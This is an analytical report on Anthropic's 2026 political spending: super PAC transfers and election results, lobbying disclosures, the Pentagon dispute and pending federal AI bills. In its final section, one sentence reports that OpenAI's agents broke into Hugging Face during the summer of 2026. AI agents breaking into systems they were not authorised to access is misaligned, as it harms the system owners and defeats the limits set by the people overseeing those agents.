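Super PACs must report their income. The table combines FEC data from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), and from its tracker page for Public First, the super PAC that works with both parties.

| | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Defending Our Values | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raised by 30 September 2026 | $20.7 million | $8.4 million | $4.9 million |
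| From Public First Action | $15.4 million | $7.9 million | $1.0 million |
| From the Public First super PAC | $4.1 million | $0.3 million | n/a |
| Cash on 30 September | $0.7 million | $0.6 million | $0.5 million |
| Spent for or against candidates by 1 December | $18.5 million | $7.9 million | None |

Public First passed nearly all the money it collected to the other two committees. Excluding those transfers, the three committees raised about $29.7 million, of which $24.3 million (82%) came from Public First Action. The public therefore doesn't know who originally gave most of the money the network spent on candidates.

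Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.0 million on Bores. It also supported the Democrats Valerie Foushee, Brian Poindexter, Colin Allred and Bob Brooks, and spent about $600,000 against a Republican, Gabriel Evans. Defending Our Values spread its money more evenly. It spent the most supporting Carlos De La Cruz in Texas ($1.5 million) and Celeste Maloy in Utah ($1.0 million), and it also backed Senator Pete Ricketts and the Senate candidate Kevin Hern. In one Florida district it supported Scott Singer and opposed his fellow Republican Daniel Franzese. Apart from the Bores race, the network spent more than twice as much through its Republican arm as through its Democratic one.

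Public First Action had enough money from other donors to pay for all of this. Its leader, Brad Carson, said it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic's first gift, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). Axios reported that it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, and only $20 million of that was Anthropic's. Even if the total includes the few million dollars that individuals gave directly to the super PACs, the nonprofit had raised more than twice as much from other donors as it had transferred by the end of September.

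These figures don't prove that the group kept to the limit, but they show that it had no need to break it if enough of the other donors' money was free for campaigning. It is unclear how much was. American charities may not fund election campaigns, so if some of those nongovernmental organisations are charities, their grants would carry a similar restriction.

### How restricted money can still help candidates

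Money is fungible, meaning that one dollar can take the place of another, so a group that spends none of Anthropic's donation on campaign ads can still spend more on campaigns because of it.

Suppose a group has $40 million that it may spend as it likes, and plans to put $25 million into education and $15 million into elections. A donor then gives it another $40 million for education only. The group can use the new money for the education it had already planned and move its own money to races:

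| | Without the gift | With the gift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free money | $40 million | $40 million |
| Restricted money | None | $40 million |
| Spent on education | $25 million | $41 million |
| Spent on elections | $15 million | $39 million |

Spending on elections rises by $24 million, although the group spends every restricted dollar on education.

The example stops at $39 million because campaigning cannot be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity. Transformer notes that people usually take this to mean that campaigning must be less than half of the group's spending. On that reading, restricted money also increases how much the group can spend on campaigns. With only $40 million, it would have to spend less than $20 million on them. If it had another $40 million and spent that on education, it could spend just under $40 million on campaigns.

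How much the gift adds to election spending depends on what the group would have done without it. If the group uses the whole gift for new education work, its election budget stays at $15 million. The gift can also change how much other people give. Some may decide that a group with Anthropic's support doesn't need their money, while others may see the gift as a sign that the group is worth funding.

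Public First Action's figures don't suggest that it put as much money as it could into campaigns. Other donors gave it about $60 million. With that money alone, the half rule would have let it spend almost $30 million on elections, as long as the rest went to other work. It had transferred $24.3 million by the end of September. Anthropic's gifts may have spared it from using other donors' money for education, but transfers of that size would have been legal without them.

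The July gift doesn't seem to have caused a surge in campaign spending either. The three committees had a combined total of less than $2 million in cash at the end of September. By 1 December they had spent about $26.4 million on candidates, less than they had raised by the end of September. A group that wanted to spend a new $20 million on campaigns would probably have sent them more in the months before a general election. It could still use the money for future races, or could have sent some of it to the committees after September.

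Deciding what counts as influencing an election is a harder problem. In the spring, Public First Action ran an ad saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Because the ad doesn't tell anyone how to vote, it could qualify as issue advertising, and the group might consider it a proper use of Anthropic's money. But it would still improve most viewers' opinion of a politician who has to win elections. This weakens Anthropic's promise more directly than fungibility does, because it doesn't require moving money between accounts. Anthropic could fix much of the problem by ruling out ads that praise or criticise anyone running for office that year.

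### Donations by Amodei and his employees

The contractor ban applies to a company's money, not to personal donations from its executives and staff. Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC on 4 May. The committee can spend it for or against candidates (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026).

Five other employees together gave Public First more than $2 million in June, according to Citation Needed's list of dated donations. Peter Lofgren gave $999,900, Shauna Kravec $500,000, Jan Leike $400,000, Nicholas Joseph $250,000 and Adam Jermyn $5,000. Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also gave $100,000 to each of the two party-focused committees. In all, Amodei and his staff gave the three super PACs about $3.4 million, roughly a seventh of what the nonprofit gave them.

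Nearly all of this money probably went to allies of the Bores campaign. Public First raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter and transferred $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios. One transfer, of $2 million, came on 12 June, within days of the largest staff donations and 11 days before the New York primary.

Anthropic employees also gave directly to Bores. Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* lists 56 contributions from them, worth $186,000. Staff at OpenAI, whose president was helping to fund the campaign against Bores, gave him $57,500.

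In April Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC, a corporate political action committee that gives to candidates of both parties. Its money comes from voluntary employee contributions of up to $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Such committees are common at large companies, and this one is legally separate from the $40 million. But through AnthroPAC and the personal gifts, people at Anthropic were taking part in the 2026 elections, even if the company's donations were kept out of them.

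### The primary in New York's 12th district

The network's biggest campaign was for Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer. He led the effort to pass the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, and in 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to win the seat.

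Leading the Future had opposed Bores's original bill but accepted the weaker version that became law. It made him its main target anyway, and he said its donors had pledged $10 million to stop him. Its Democratic affiliate, Think Big, paid for the attack ads, which focused on his past work for Palantir, a software company co-founded by one of Leading the Future's donors. Bores said he had left Palantir because of its work on immigration enforcement.

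When Jobs and Democracy PAC joined the race in February, the candidate's opponents had already spent $1.1 million. According to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, the two sides shared polls with the publication in March. The results were starkly different, and each side claimed that its ads were working.

Most of the money on Bores's side came very late. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 10 June, lists a running total of $3.9 million for the race. The PAC's final total was $15.0 million by Transformer's count and $13.2 million by Citation Needed's. Either way, it reported well over half of its spending in the last two weeks. Other groups also supported Bores, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a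 $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that AI safety groups spent a total of $19 million for Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him.

Bores's opponents used the support against him. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were trying to send Bores to Congress. Jack Schlossberg, a rival candidate, told Bores he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores replied that the fight was between ideologies, not companies. By then Anthropic had disclosed the restriction on its donation. The restriction may have kept the company within the law, but reporters and candidates still treated the super PACs' money as Anthropic's.

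Bores lost on 23 June to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

Public First Action's candidate lost, but the result was only a small setback for its policies. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Before the vote, Carson had called Lasher "very good on AI issues too" and said his own side would "win either way". That makes it harder to justify spending so much to choose between the two candidates. Adam Kovacevich of the industry group Chamber of Progress thinks the network wanted to be able to claim it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

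The $19 million spent for Bores was nearly matched, because Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, put $10 million behind Lasher on top of the $8 million spent against Bores. Lasher was also the favourite. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group, says that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning. This is only weak evidence that the attacks backfired, because Calvin's organisation wants more politicians like Bores and candidates often rise in the polls as voters get to know them.

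AI may not have decided many votes. It ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to Americans in polling by Blue Rose Research, which Rogelberg cites, although it had risen in importance more than any other issue.

Kovacevich thinks both networks were partly trying to influence other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target, and Public First Action wanted to show that it will support them. The vote in one district can't show whether either message worked. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill now knows that groups on both sides could spend millions of dollars, and that Bores lost even with more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him.

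## What Anthropic's lobbying disclosures show and leave out

Anthropic also lobbies Congress and the executive branch directly. Federal law requires quarterly reports on this lobbying, so the company has to disclose more about it than about its gifts to Public First Action. The reports show roughly how much Anthropic spent and which subjects it raised, but not what it asked for.

### What a company must report

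The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers contact with federal officials, including members of Congress and their staff, White House staff, agency heads, political appointees and senior military officers. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a company with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. An employee counts as a lobbyist if they contact officials more than once and spend at least 20% of their time on lobbying over any three-month period.

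A registered company reports a single total for its lobbying expenses every quarter. This only has to be a good faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000, according to Justia's *Sec. 1604*. The total includes fees paid to outside lobbying firms and the cost of research and preparation for meetings. The company also lists the issues and bills it lobbied on, the chambers of Congress and agencies it contacted, and its lobbyists and their relevant past government jobs.

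The disclosure form has no space for the company's position, so it doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed a bill. The company also doesn't have to name the officials it met or divide its spending between issues. The report therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic spent most of its budget on safety standards, for example, or on energy permits.

The totals are therefore easy to misread. Anthropic has publicly asked for binding rules, and POGO, a government watchdog, notes in its investigation *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that some companies favour more oversight. POGO also quotes the safety advocate Brendan Steinhauser, who says that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". He is wrong about Anthropic, but the lobbying reports alone couldn't prove it. If Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction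 power, as Newsquawk reported second-hand, that lobbying would appear under the same general heading as a request for stricter rules.

The reports also leave out state lobbying, such as Anthropic's work on the Illinois law, because the act covers only federal officials. Chief executives can lobby without being named if it takes up less than a fifth of their time. The Washington Examiner reported in April that Amodei was due to meet Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. He is not among the seven lobbyists Anthropic listed for that quarter. The company would still have to include the cost of any lobbying he did in its total.

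### How much Anthropic spends

Anthropic spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) put its first-quarter spending at $360,000, and Legis1, a lobbying data service, put its third-quarter spending at $1.01 million. Spending fell in the fourth quarter for the first time since late 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

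Lobbying spending soon began growing again. Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times the figure a year earlier. It spent $1.97 million in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Its total for the first half of the year was about $3.5 million, more than it spent in all of 2025.

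The table compares these figures with those of five other companies. The 2025 figures for the others come from two Axios articles, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The 2026 figures also come from Axios, except Nvidia's second-quarter figure, which comes from The Next Web, and the first-quarter figures for Microsoft and Nvidia, which come from Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies.

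| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $5.8 million | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.6 million | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.0 million | $2.6 million | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.01 million | $1.56 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
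| OpenAI | $0.92 million | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Counts of lobbying spending can differ between sources. For the first quarter of 2026, Tech Oversight reports $4.1 million for Alphabet, Google's parent company, while Axios reports $2.9 million for Google.

Anthropic nearly doubled its spending over these three quarters, but Meta still spent three times as much. The gap is probably smaller for AI policy alone, because Meta also lobbies on privacy, children's online safety and many other subjects that matter less to Anthropic.

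Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). POGO put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier.

POGO's figures aren't comparable with those in the table. They imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the companies' own totals add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added the amounts that outside lobbying firms reported separately, which would count some fees twice. Subtracting the other two companies' usual spending from $7.5 million would therefore exaggerate Anthropic's share. As a rough guess, Anthropic spent about $2.4 million if its spending grew by the same 23%.

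Anthropic's lobbying team is still small. Six companies, including Anthropic, together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026), and more than half of them worked for Alphabet or Meta. Anthropic listed seven employees in its report, three of them new. The new lobbyists included Benjamin Merkel, who had been the Biden White House's liaison to the Senate, and Justin Maturo, who had worked at the Defense Department. The existing team included Jared Powell, a former chief of staff to the Republican congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers.

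### Safety rules and business interests

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter covers more than 20 issues and bills. The table sorts the main ones by whether they concern rules for AI, Anthropic's own business, or both.

| Interest | Issues in the report |
| --- | --- |
| Mainly rules for AI | AI legislation, regulations and standards; AI oversight; children's online safety; bills on AI and jobs |
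| Mainly Anthropic's business | Defense Department procurement; supply chain risk; energy infrastructure; AI in health care; funding for the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, an AI research programme |
| Both | Export controls; distillation; cybersecurity; the acceptable use policy for military customers; bills on military AI |

Energy is the clearest business interest in Anthropic's lobbying. Data centres need a lot of electricity, and in the first quarter Anthropic lobbied on permits and grid connections. Easier permits would help it train and run larger models, but they have little to do with the safeguards that Public First Action campaigns for.

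Export controls are harder to classify. Anthropic lobbied on a federal rule and at least three bills about them, including the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. It presents chip controls as a national security measure, but they also hold back its Chinese competitors. In June the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's own models, so the company had reason to support controls on chips and oppose controls on Claude in the same quarter. The report would list both arguments as "export controls". Anthropic listed Commerce and the Treasury among the agencies it contacted that quarter, but not in the first quarter.

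Anthropic added cybersecurity to its lobbying disclosures in the second quarter. This fits its public warnings about Claude Mythos, but the company also sells AI models to businesses that want to protect their software. A rule requiring more security testing could make the public safer and bring Anthropic more customers.

The number of entries is a poor guide to Anthropic's priorities because the company repeated almost the same list under three headings (computers, science and defence). The report doesn't show where the company's lobbyists spent their time, and the general entry on AI legislation could cover anything from a brief conversation to weeks of work on a bill's text.

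The second-quarter report also came too early to cover the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft bill, so any lobbying on either over the summer belongs in the third-quarter report. Gold found that AI labs were lobbying on antitrust by then, which is relevant to Amodei's plan for the leading companies to agree on limits to the pace of progress.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Three of the entries, on procurement, supply chain risk and the acceptable use policy, come from a conflict with the Defense Department. An acceptable use policy sets out what customers may do with a company's models. Anthropic wanted to prohibit the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States (McCarthy, 2026, *Mis-Anthropic*). The department and the company clashed over these limits, including how they would apply in classified work, while Trump administration officials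 called Anthropic "woke".

In March the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election*). Such a label can shut a supplier out of military work. Anthropic went to court, and a judge temporarily blocked the designation, the Washington Examiner reported. In April Trump said a deal for the military to use Anthropic's models was still possible.

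Commercial interest alone doesn't explain Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because the company had a lot of money at stake in its contract and could have protected its military business by dropping the two limits. After the designation, its lobbying served both its policy and its business. Persuading Congress to restrict autonomous weapons would have supported the policy, and persuading officials to remove the label would have protected sales. In the second quarter, Anthropic also lobbied on two Senate bills about military AI, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act and the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, but its disclosure report doesn't show whether it supported them.

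Anthropic didn't list the Defense Department among the agencies it lobbied in either quarter. It may have made its case to Congress and the White House instead. Some talks with the Pentagon may not have counted as lobbying, because the law exempts communications that a government contract requires. The exemption doesn't cover attempts to change policy or win a new contract.

Other companies have sought the administration's favour in ways that don't appear in lobbying totals. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Meta helped pay for the new White House ballroom, according to Fortune (2026). Meta also hired Dina Powell McCormick, a former Trump adviser, to help lead its AI strategy, while Anthropic made no similar hire.

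### Comparing the lobbying with the $40 million

Anthropic's two gifts to Public First Action totaled more than 11 times what it spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026. They also exceeded what Meta spent on lobbying in all of 2025, which was about $26 million over the four quarters. Axios (2025) reported $8 million for the first quarter.

This comparison gives a sense of scale, but adding the two amounts to say that Anthropic spent $43.5 million on lobbying would be misleading. The lobbying total covers work that Anthropic directed, on subjects including energy, health care and AI safety. The $40 million went to Public First Action, a separate organisation that can use it for advertising, research, public education and lobbying. Public First Action may spend the money over several years, while a lobbying report covers three months.

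Adding the donation to the total from all lobbying reports could also count some of the money twice. If Public First Action hires lobbyists with some of Anthropic's money, it has to report that expense itself.

The group's lobbying reports wouldn't necessarily name Anthropic as a backer. An organisation that contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter to another group's lobbying must be named in that group's reports only if it also takes an active part in planning or supervising the work. Choosing lobbyists or setting legislative priorities would count as active participation, but "merely donating" would not, whatever the amount.

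Public First Action also spent about $100,000 on an ad praising Representative Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). An ad like this may affect how she votes, but it isn't a lobbying contact because it addresses the public.

### Advice to presidential candidates

In October 2026 Anthropic was recruiting someone to run a "presidential engagement program" for the 2028 election. According to Forlini, the new team would work with candidates from both parties, help Anthropic's leaders set political strategy and manage the company's political funding. The job description includes mapping the likely candidates, teaching them and their advisers about AI policy "on equal terms", and preparing for party conventions and the presidential transition.

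Much of this work could take place without appearing in a lobbying report. A sitting senator who runs for president is still a covered official, but a former governor or a business executive isn't. Anthropic could therefore help a candidate who isn't covered write an AI policy without making a lobbying contact, even though the advice could shape federal law if the candidate won.

Bruce Freed, who runs the Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini that he had not seen a company set up such a formal programme before. He thought it was aimed at "shaping or staving off government regulation or oversight". "Shaping" seems right, but "staving off" is hard to reconcile with Amodei's calls for an agency that could stop a model from being trained. Katie Harbath, a technology policy consultant, saw the programme as an early start at building relationships with whoever takes office in 2029.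 Anthropic did not immediately respond to Forlini's request for comment.

Offering the same help to both parties would make the programme fairer than backing one candidate. But if one team handles both policy advice and political funding, candidates may wonder whether accepting the advice will affect the funding. Anthropic could reduce that concern by giving the two jobs to separate teams and publishing the material it gives to candidates.

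### Grants to groups that warn about AI

Critics also suspect Anthropic's allies of paying other people to spread its message. In September, Crozier (2026) reported in a Washington Examiner investigation, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, that allies of the company were backing organisations that warn about the harms of AI. In August, Briceno (2026) wrote in a Fox News article, *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, that Time and The Verge had not told readers that a nonprofit backed by an Anthropic investor was funding their AI reporters through journalism fellowships.

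The Tarbell Center, which pays the salaries of journalists at several news organisations, had already answered a similar complaint in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Its executive director, Cillian Crosson, said it "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors" and that the fellows and their newsrooms had complete autonomy. The center says it chooses fellows for their journalism and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment".

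These replies address control over individual articles, but a donor can influence coverage without that control. Paying for more reporters who cover AI will probably produce more stories about AI's dangers, even if the donor never sees a draft. The sums are also growing. According to Editor and Publisher's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026), a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, apparently the Tarbell Center, has pledged $10 million for AI journalism by the end of 2027. News organisations should therefore disclose the funding, as NBC did when it told readers that the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI, partly funds the center.

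But grants from Anthropic's investors are not grants from Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, one of the investors Erickson named, co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, seven years before Anthropic was founded. He could have funded both because he was worried about AI, without Anthropic asking him to. He might still profit if the warnings led to rules that favoured Anthropic, which is a conflict of interest even if he is sincere.

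The groups that warn about AI would probably be kinder to Anthropic if it controlled them. Encode's general counsel was among the harshest critics of the draft bill. On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic planned to go public, the Center for AI Safety signed a joint statement accusing the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The center announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

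## What has changed in Congress

By early December 2026, ten months after Anthropic's first gift, Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 7 December 2026) describes a federal standard as something the next Congress might produce. Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), and they take over in January.

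### How the candidates did

The AI super PACs spent most of their money well before November. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis, the two main networks put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million in the New York race that Alex Bores lost. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

The table lists general election races in which the networks had a stake. Most of the figures come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Vote shares are as of the morning after the election, and some of the spending took place during the primaries.

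| Race | Network | Spending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
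| Florida, 25th district | Public First | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Texas, 35th district | Public First | $1.5 million for Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First | $600,000 against Gabriel Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

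The South Carolina figure includes spending by a linked super PAC that campaigns for data centres. Other counts of spending in the state are as low as $3.2 million.

Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, a Higher Ground Institute guide, adds four results for Public First's side. The Democrats Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener won, and the Republican Alex Mealer lost. Counting Evans's defeat as a Democratic win, the network's side won all four of its Democratic races in this group and one of its five Republican races. A strong year for Democrats would produce almost the same pattern even if the network had spent nothing.

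The Florida race came closest to a direct contest between the two networks. Public First's Republican arm outspent Leading the Future by more than three to one there but lost. The one Republican winner it backed, Ricketts, had much more help from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PACs spent $13.5 million against his opponent. That was about 50 times what Public First spent for him, so it's hard to credit Public First with his victory.

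Leading the Future did badly in close races, though its exact record depends on which races count as close. Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that it was involved in only one competitive race, South Carolina, and lost it. Gage counts three losses in three races. Sataua also lists Moskowitz's race among the most competitive, which would make the record one win in four. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

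Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future did badly, but most of the Republicans backed by Public First also lost, and Public First's strategy depends on having allies in both parties.

### Why a high win rate proves little

Nearly all the candidates a super PAC backs can win even if its money has no effect. Suppose it backs 60 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning without its help, and four who each have an even chance. On average, about 60 of the 64 would win anyway, a success rate of 94%.

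The cryptocurrency super PAC network Fairshake said its candidates had won 86 of its 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had backed candidates who lost.

Backing favourites may still be useful, because the winner may be grateful and other members of Congress may notice that the network rewards its friends. But these candidates were going to Congress anyway, so the win rate doesn't show whether voters responded to the ads.

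Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, two groups that attack candidates friendly to the AI industry, targeted a total of 11 candidates in the general election, and all 11 lost. This perfect record in close races can mislead because, as Gage warns, most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The groups would probably have done nearly as well by picking vulnerable Republicans and ignoring AI.

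### What Public First Action paid for

Anthropic's $40 million was for education and policy work, so the super PACs' results are weak evidence of its effect. Much less is known about what Public First Action bought with it.

Public First Action launched its first ad on 12 February, the day Anthropic announced its first gift. The ad ran in Tennessee and supported two bills from Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). One was the Kids Online Safety Act. The other, the TRUMP America AI Act, sought to put into law the president's call for a national AI framework in his executive order against state AI laws. This is surprising because the group opposes overriding state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards, though it makes sense if the group thought Blackburn's bill had strong enough safeguards.

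The group's other known ads include the spring ad about Josh Gottheimer in New Jersey and one praising Nikki Budzinski of Illinois, which cost about $100,000. Its largest known expense by far is the $15 million project to support Republican lawmakers, about half of which is advertising. The ads whose wording is public are about children or "safeguards" in general. None includes an appeal to support licensed evaluators or a power to block models, the parts of Anthropic's programme that Congress is arguing about.

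The group also planned to send candidates for Congress, governor and attorney general a questionnaire on transparency, children, jobs, national security, whistleblowers and the balance between federal and state law. A questionnaire costs almost nothing and gets candidates to take a position before anyone lobbies them on a particular bill.

Most of Public First Action's money is publicly unaccounted for. It had raised more than $100 million by late July and had given $24.3 million to its super PACs by the end of September. Even if it also spent all $15 million on its Republican project, that leaves about $60 million. Some of this was probably still unspent, since Brad Carson told Axios in April that the group had more than $50 million in cash.

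Coverage of the group gives no figure for its spending on lobbying Congress. The group's 2026 tax return should show its total spending in broad categories, but it won't be due until at least May 2027 if the group's accounts follow the calendar year. So nobody outside the group can say what Anthropic's $40 million has paid for or how much of it remains.

### The bills

The main federal bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June. The draft combined twice-yearly audits of the leading labs with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

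Obernolte and Trahan then took out the frontier safety provisions and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Obernolte is the sponsor. According to the Ripon Advance, the bill has five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act hasn't become law, and the limited public coverage of its progress doesn't establish whether any committee has held a hearing on the bill itself. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it.

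On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a more modest bill, Obernolte's proposal to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre already exists inside the Commerce Department, so the bill would protect it from a future secretary who wanted to close it. Members of Congress can agree on this much more easily than on giving the government power over private companies.

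*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) described dozens of bills in the two chambers, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. In the Senate, a bipartisan proposal from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar stalled in July, reportedly over Anthropic's objections. If that second-hand report is right, Anthropic's clearest effect on any federal AI bill in 2026 was to hold this one up, through its own lobbying rather than through Public First Action.

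### Where the parties divide

Democrats disagree mainly over what they would give up for a federal law. Trahan was willing to accept limits on state law in exchange for audits, but other House Democrats were not, at least in June. Some of the party's voters also dislike data centres, high electricity bills and technology billionaires, and a law requiring Anthropic to hire an evaluator addresses none of these. Democrats who promised to stand up to the industry could well consider the FRONTIER Act irrelevant.

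Republicans Obernolte and Franklin backed a bill that would let the commerce secretary stop a model, while President Trump still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted any deal to be based on preemption of state laws. The industry's main request had been a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but nearly every Republican senator joined the 99 to 1 vote to remove it from a budget bill in July 2025, months before Public First Action existed.

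### Would Congress have moved anyway?

The Senate vote is one of several reasons to doubt that Anthropic's money changed many minds. Most voters were worried about AI long before the company donated. In August 2023, 52% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that the increased use of AI in daily life made them "more concerned than excited", up from 38% the previous December. A year later, and a year and a half before the first donation, Pew asked whether people were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. 58% said not far enough, and 21% said too far.

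The polling since then is harder to interpret. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combines two subjects, and some of those voters may have been thinking only of a new data centre near them. People also tend to say yes when asked whether something mattered to them. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that more people named other factors, including corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

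Ballot measures are clearer evidence because people were voting on a single issue. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local measures in ten states, but those results give Congress almost no information about how to supervise frontier models.

Many candidates had also decided for themselves that attacking the technology industry would help them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about holding the industry to account, and cites estimates of about $60 million in spending. It finds only two ads from Democrats and their allies that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The group wants Democrats to keep using this message, so its judgement that the message works deserves some scepticism. But campaigns test their ads before paying to broadcast them, and the number of campaigns that chose this subject shows that Public First Action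 was far from alone in raising it.

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and AI company employees issued public warnings. By mid-September, lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI, though perhaps not quickly, according to *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026). Such incidents and warnings reach every congressional office at once, including those that super PACs have not targeted.

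The FRONTIER Act came from a draft published on 4 June. The break-in and Anthropic's second gift both came in July, too late to have prompted that draft. The first gift came early enough to have had some influence, but so did the Pew polls, the state laws and the failed moratorium.

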